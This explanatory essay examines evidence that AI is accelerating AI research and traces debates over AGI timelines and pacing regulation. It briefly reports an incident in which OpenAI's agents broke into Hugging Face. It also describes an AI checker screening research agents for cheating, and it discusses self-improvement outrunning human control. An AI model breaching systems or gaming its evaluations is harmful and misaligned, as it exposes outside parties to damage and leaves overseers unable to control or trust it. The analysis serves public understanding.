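Counts of code can also rise when nobody has done any extra work. Becker and colleagues pointed out that programmers using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several.

Even useful code is only part of a finished product. Suppose coding is a third of the work of releasing a new version, and AI makes coding three times as fast while design, testing and talking to customers take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the company would release new versions only about 29 per cent faster.

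This probably affects AI companies less than ordinary software firms, because they don't need customers to run an experiment, though they still need someone to check it. Anthropic said that human review had become a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew, so it had Claude review every proposed change as well. It calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, which would still leave most of them for people to find.

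Epoch AI found some evidence at OpenAI too. It studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change. By their estimates, a single contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of days. The models may share a bias, but that would be less likely to explain the growth over time.

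### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents had also done some research themselves, beyond writing code for researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

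A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw how it scored. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. A second AI checked their code for cheating, and the researchers rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

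The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent. Running five agents for 48 hours costs at most about $960 in fees, enough to pay one researcher for little more than six hours at the study's rate.

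The study acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not see how their ideas scored and then improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A person would also do better with 150 attempts, but no person will make that many in two days, and that speed is part of the agents' advantage. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

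This was research on making models safer, and a self-improvement loop needs research on making them more capable. The daily work is much the same in both: propose a way to train a model, train it, score it and try again. Scale is the larger obstacle. An agent that learns by trying everything is well suited to experiments that take half an hour on one chip. Nobody can try 150 versions of a training run that takes months and uses a whole data centre, so choosing what to try matters far more at that scale.

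### Choosing what to try

The models did badly on that kind of choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which of the two was better. The right answers came from experienced researchers, who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly about them. Fable 5, the best model, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

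With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from random guessing. The test could also have missed a small real ability. Newer models did not obviously do better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, and the title of her write-up begins *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

People are not very good at judging research either. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched one another only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they discussed their choices and only strong opinions were counted. Keeping only the pairs with a clear difference in score raised it to 77 per cent. Some research judgements may therefore be one expert's opinion, and a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

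Anthropic's own evidence is similarly mixed. The company found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, then showed models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

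Anthropic gives a good reason not to make too much of this weakness. It argues that great ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It estimates that setting a direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share is 5 per cent, then by Amdahl's law people could keep doing all of it and research could still go up to 20 times as fast, given enough computing power. But a bad direction wastes all the work that follows, so a lab with fast agents and poor judgement might only get through its failed projects sooner.

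### A speed limit on the loop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic called for a law in September 2026 (Amodei 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. His second reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He argued that a delay of even a year or two would give researchers time to study these faults in models that actually have them, which had not been possible in 2023.

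On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made the proposal concrete in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen.

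Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum in his passage on the speed limit, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At one end are things AI companies have done for years, such as using a model to write code that filters data. At the other is a model that builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without anybody intervening or understanding what is happening. Amodei calls this "full RSI". He says AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously. The waiting period is a way to draw a line between the two ends.

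Amodei does not want to stop AI development altogether. He says this is because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Work on safety and security is exempt from the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure. The wait is only a very small step toward what the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, had called for in June. Howard argued that a company that has the best model and wants everyone to slow down should make sure it can't use that model itself.

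A wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the company does as much work as people alone would do in 28 days, instead of 42. With the new model, it can make up the difference in less than five days. On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days causes a delay of 20 to 30 days. The rule would slow research much more in a real runaway, where a company might train a better model every month and would always have to work with one that was two or three generations old.

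Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, supports the idea but wants longer waits. His group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay in training would add only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates this. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Twelve days before Amodei's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

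Amodei's words are useful evidence on Sacks's claim because they partly support each side. He has better information than almost anyone, and he says that a version of the loop has started. He also says that the full version has not, although claiming that it had would have strengthened his case for a law at the time. He is still an interested party, and he gives no figure to support "drastically faster".

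### Faster research and a runaway loop

If AI was speeding up its own development, engineers should have written more code in 2026 and models should have improved faster. On Epoch AI's index, the average score of the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rose by 10.3 points in the nine months from August 2025 to May 2026 and by 10.6 points in the five months to October, nearly twice the pace. But Epoch's adjustments to the scale could account for about 3 points of the later gain, and without those points progress was only about a third faster. The faster pace fits Amodei's account of the summer and the report in November that evaluators believed Anthropic's pace had doubled. The index doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the extra chips.

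Sacks's claim was right in August 2025 but had become misleading by the end of 2026. Anthropic was in a loop in the sense that AI was helping to build better AI, which then helped more. Its engineers' output of code rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, as each new model took on more of the work. But nobody has produced evidence of a loop that keeps accelerating without people. METR thought that even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. People were still choosing the problems, checking much of the work and waiting for chips.

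Sacks's claim in November 2025 that AI was not on that track "just yet" was more careful and has held up better. How long it remains true depends less on how fast AI works than on how much of the research people still have to do. If people do a fifth of it, even the fastest model can't make research overall more than five times as fast. If their share fell to a twentieth, the limit would be twenty times.

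## What "imminent" meant, and how each side revised its view

In 2025 the two sides argued about whether AGI was "imminent", but hardly anyone defined the word. Krishnan said that events had disproved the notion of "imminent AGI". Sacks thought Silicon Valley was giving up an "imminent AGI narrative", and critics replied that AGI might well be imminent. They could all have been right, because they used the word for periods from a few months to more than ten years.

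### How soon is imminent?

On All-In, Sacks attacked forecasts made in 2023 that AGI would arrive in "two to three years". The latest deadline implied by those forecasts is December 2026.

Krishnan did not say what period he meant by "imminent". Mowshowitz thought his claim reasonable if he meant the next six months, or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had in development. Mowshowitz used "imminent" to mean years rather than decades. By that standard, even Marcus expected AGI imminently, since he predicted it would arrive between 2033 and 2040, 8 to 15 years away, and called 2029 "awfully unlikely". His New York Times essay gave no such dates and appeared under a headline calling imminent superintelligence a fever dream that was breaking, so few readers would have guessed that he expected AGI within about 15 years.

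Some people inside the companies expected it much sooner. At the end of August 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still thought powerful AI was on track to be "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027", though he said there were many reasons it might not happen.

| Meaning of "imminent" | Forecasts it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year of GPT-5, to August 2026 | Hardly any; this is the narrowest reading of Krishnan | Expired without AGI, on demanding definitions |
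| Two to three years from 2023, to December 2026 | The narrative Sacks attacked, Musk's 2025 or 2026, Clark's end of 2026 | Nearly expired, with the same result |
| Two to three years from GPT-5, to August 2028 | Amodei's powerful AI by 2027, the most likely year in *AI 2027*, Altman's automated researcher by 2028 | Open |
| Within Trump's second term, to January 2029 | Marcus's prediction that AGI will not come by then | Open |
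| Years rather than decades, to about 2040 | Schmidt's 2028 to 2030, Karpathy's decade or more, Marcus's 2033 to 2040 | Open |

Sacks and Krishnan did well on the forecasts whose deadlines have passed. In November 2026, none of the public models that Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees on any task, so the models were not yet doing most intellectual work as well as skilled people.

Under looser definitions, AGI may already have arrived. In August 2026 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested in a conversation with a16z that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal publication, that AGI is "a deliberately vague term" and that some people thought Claude Fable already qualified. He saw no point in arguing with them. If they are right, a 2023 forecast of AGI in three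 years was roughly right. But Sacks had described the 2023 narrative as a belief in smarter-than-human AI that could do everything. Kokotajlo would call that superintelligence, and he said that nobody had it yet.

### From a date to a policy

Sacks wanted investors and policymakers to apply "a more normal logic" once they saw that no takeoff was under way. The two groups need different things from a forecast.

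An investor who expects one company to capture nearly all the value of AI should buy shares in that company and little else. In the August post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks instead expected many specialised applications to solve "last mile" problems, which involve fitting a general model to a particular customer's task. He called this great news for startups. His reasoning is sound as long as no model company pulls far ahead while the investor still owns the shares. But a venture fund usually lasts about ten years, so for one that started in 2025, this condition would have to hold until about 2035. The models were close in the summer of 2025, but that is weak evidence about a period that long.

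His argument about policy was weaker. He said on the podcast that the backlash in state legislatures was "all based on" fantastical ideas about the next two to three years, but his own later examples contradict this. The laws against algorithmic discrimination that he criticised in November 2025 concern decisions that businesses were already making with software, so a forecast about AGI is no reason to pass or reject them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss" and other immediate harms (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

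Timing matters more for a law like California's SB 1047, which was aimed at the most powerful models, but these models can do serious harm before they amount to AGI. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also judged that Astra, then unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. A legislator certain that AGI was 20 years away could still want a law about either problem.

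Marcus agreed with Sacks that AGI was not close but drew a very different lesson. In late 2025 he complained in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its national policy around a mistaken idea of AI and was rebuilding its economy "at enormous expense around a myth". Sacks wanted the investment boom to continue. They disagreed about how much good or harm today's AI would do, and no date for AGI could have resolved that disagreement.

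### Medians and early chances

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that moderate differences in timelines hardly matter for deciding what to do. He thought someone whose median estimate for AGI is 15 years should act much like someone whose median is six, because both would consider AGI within ten years likely enough to justify strong action. He thought the chance of an early arrival mattered more, and he would expect a substantial change of strategy if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

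A simple model shows how far this holds. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. With a median of m years, the chance that it comes within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

If the median forecast is six years until AGI, the chance of AGI within three years is 29 per cent. If the median is 15 years, that chance is 13 per cent, although the chance within ten years is still 37 per cent. A later median therefore lowers the chance of AGI arriving early, and whether the difference matters depends on the downsides of acting.

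Suppose a safety law would cost 3 units over three years, and an unprepared arrival of AGI in that time would do 100 units of harm, a tenth of which the law would prevent. The law is worth having if the chance of AGI within three years is above 30 per cent. Moving the median from six years to 15 lowers that chance from 29 to 13 per cent, which doesn't change the decision, but raising the chance from 20 to 50 per cent does. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the threshold is 3 per cent, and the law is worth having under either median. If the harm would be 150 units, the threshold is 20 per cent, and the law is worth having with the six-year median but not the 15-year one. Greenblatt's rule is therefore a good one for very large harms but less reliable for moderate ones.

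Sacks's conclusion holds only if AGI is unlikely to arrive early, the harm would be small, or the law would be useless. His evidence from the summer of 2025 addressed only the likelihood of early arrival, and mostly whether a takeoff had already begun.

Real forecasts also show how little one can learn from a median. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allows.

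| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, but their 10 per cent dates are only five months apart. A government preparing for an early arrival would get nearly the same advice from all three, but would get more varied advice if it were planning pensions for 2050.

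### What a false alarm costs

Greenblatt's argument is incomplete unless it also considers the harm of acting on a danger that turns out to be distant, which Sacks spent much of 2026 warning about. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he called the pessimism of people who expect AI to do more harm than good a "self-inflicted injury". Bove (2026) reports in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* that Sacks feared 1,200 different state laws would clamp down on innovation and that the United States could lose the race as a result. Sacks also cited Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres as an example.

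These costs are real, and they fall on people who would gain from the technology. If companies build fewer data centres, everyone who uses AI pays more or waits longer. A small company that sells software in 50 states may need lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, while a large one can spread the same expense over many more customers. The figure of 1,200 needs care, though, because in August 2025 Sacks had spoken of a thousand bills going through the legislatures, and most bills never become law.

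In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed federal regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in long queues for testing and approval while China accepted no such limits. Epoch estimated that open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed models in the first half of 2026. A two-month queue would halve that lead for anyone who depends on released models. It would not slow a company's own research unless the rule also covered models that the company uses internally.

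Kahn replied that plenty of industries do well under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to food and labour regulations. China already had stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content, and America won the Cold War while closely regulating nuclear material. The restaurant example is a good answer to the claim that regulation kills competition, but it is a poor guide to the harm delay does in a race, because a restaurant doesn't permanently lose its customers when an inspection takes two months. China's labelling rules also don't address Sacks's concern, which was testing before release.

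The usual defence of precaution is that a catastrophe, unlike a bad law, cannot be reversed. Sacks has a reply, because he most feared a government that controls AI and uses it to watch and censor people, and governments seldom give up that kind of power. This is a strong argument against giving one agency the right to decide who may build AI. It is much weaker against rules that require companies to report accidents or let outsiders test their models, because those rules give officials information without letting them choose which companies succeed.

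### Motives

The New York Times reported on Sacks's investments in November 2025, and on 1 December Fortune published a newsletter headlined "It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar". Light regulation would help many of the 400 or more AI-related companies in which he and his firm had stakes. The effect of these investments on his view of AGI is less clear, since an investor in AI companies might equally gain from telling people that AGI is close.

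In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors. Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, answered that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks of a technology with enormous benefits. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the poll can't show what effect the donations had. Adelstein also argued that "some wealthy people" agreeing about a risk is no argument against it.

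Sacks's main charge against Anthropic was still regulatory capture. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

The dispute became more specific in October, when Sacks criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, since GPT-4, from 2023, probably took about that many operations to train, and more startups will exceed a fixed threshold at that level as chips get cheaper. A revenue exemption of the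 kind Amodei described would remove most of the problem.

Critics with no stake in Sacks's companies were also suspicious of Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Unlike Sacks, Karpf thought the existing race among lightly regulated companies was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". His suspicion led him to favour more government control, because he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, while Sacks's led him to favour less.

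Accusations about motive also conflicted. Marcus called *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic because it made their technology look so powerful. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on *All-In* that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. Talk of danger may both promote these companies and hurt their business. A person's interests are a good reason to check a claim that rests on their word alone, such as Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, but they don't affect whether a model can finish a twelve-hour task or whether a proof is correct.

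### The *AI 2027* dates move back, then forward

In late 2025 *AI 2027* seemed to concede part of Sacks's case. On 22 November its forecasters added a note reminding readers that their medians had been later than 2027 even when they published it. Their forecasts had since moved later still. Kokotajlo wrote that "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which gave the new dates as the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence.

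Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed". He wrote that Krishnan was angry at having been misled, and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. He also firmly predicted that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term.

Both men were right to say that the authors had become less confident about 2027, but wrong to treat a later median as proof that AGI would not come that year, because the forecast still left a real chance that it would. The authors also kept the later dates for only a few months.

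| Published | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| Winter of 2025–26 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median late 2029. Superintelligence: 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely during 2027 |

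AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found in February that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, the takeoff fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, which would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Leaving aside any help from AI itself, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff.

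In August they also tried a method that does not depend on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the amount above one) doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. For the extra speed to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain, because METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in its experiments, though it thought those figures were too low.

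The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a harder test than the automated coder, and as recently as August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 per cent chance that it would be met by the end of 2028. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

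Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. If speed-ups multiply, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure they used. They calculated that this was five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. In their models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

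METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. By the same arithmetic, AI's own contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. The low end would be an ordinary productivity gain, while the high end would mean that much of the loop was already running. The authors wrote their update quickly, said it might contain errors, and could not work out why their model had failed to predict the acceleration. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those methods rely on Anthropic's data about itself, so the rough agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

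The two comparisons with the scenario are also in tension, because the measured quantities were behind schedule in the summer but the speed-up from AI was ahead of schedule in November. Perhaps weaker models help research more than the forecasters had supposed, or perhaps METR's estimate is too high. Either way, the forecasters moved their dates years later and then years earlier within twelve months, so they did not have precise knowledge. Anyone who cited the first change as evidence against imminent AGI should give some weight to the second.

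### Forecasters outside the group

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence of what AI can do when a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence of how well it can choose research directions, because nobody can check those choices quickly.

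Mowshowitz said in 2025 that he would be very surprised if Clark's timetable held. In November 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but added, "We also might not." Even with that caveat, a real chance within a year is a large claim.

The researcher Ege Erdil still expected a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. But he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Greenblatt had suggested that people should argue hard about timelines when the chance of a very early arrival, within two years, is above about 25 per cent. Erdil's estimate was not far below that threshold, though he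 was one of the more sceptical participants in the debate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took between six and 18 months.

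One of Amodei's predictions roughly follows this rule. In March 2025 he said AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but it did not. Fourteen months later Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the new code at Anthropic, though other companies may not have reached that level. Applied to Clark's forecast of powerful AI in 16 months, the rule gives a range from December 2026 to August 2029. This is a crude extrapolation from short forecasts to a much harder one, but it suggests that Sacks was right to doubt the companies' dates and should have pushed them back by a few years at most.

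### Sacks in 2026

Sacks revised his view little and mostly turned to other subjects. In January he warned at Davos about pessimism and state laws. In the summer he mocked Anthropic for racing towards the self-improvement it warned about, and he used the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to argue against regulation. a16z re-released his November 2025 interview in July, but this added no new arguments.

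In the August dispute, Kahn reports, Sacks wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize". The remark is consistent with Sacks's long-standing fear of concentrated power. But it is harder to reconcile with his description of AI a year earlier as a more normal technology race, because few people would call an ordinary product too powerful for one company to control.

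*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The challenge is fair, and Anthropic's later 14-day wait shows that a company can do something alone. But a company that stops alone for long will be overtaken by rivals a few months behind, and competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. On the day Sacks asked his question, CBS News published the interview in which he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. Two months before October, he had attacked the idea of any AI regulator. By October his position was softer, and he allowed that some ideas in the bill he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

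Sacks did not return to his August 2025 claims about takeoff in any of these statements. He neither repeated nor withdrew his verdict that the forecasts were wrong, and he did not offer a date for AGI or say what he thought of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

Sacks came closest to revising his view in August 2026, on the number of companies in the race. According to a machine-made summary of an episode, StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, he argued that frontier AI was consolidating into a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI that could keep charging premium prices. A year earlier he had celebrated five strong American competitors and warned that the field might narrow to a few once the investment boom ended, but it was apparently narrowing while the boom continued. Google's best model was still within about three points of the leaders on Epoch's index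 in October 2026, so if Sacks was right about the duopoly, similar benchmark scores had not been enough to prevent it.
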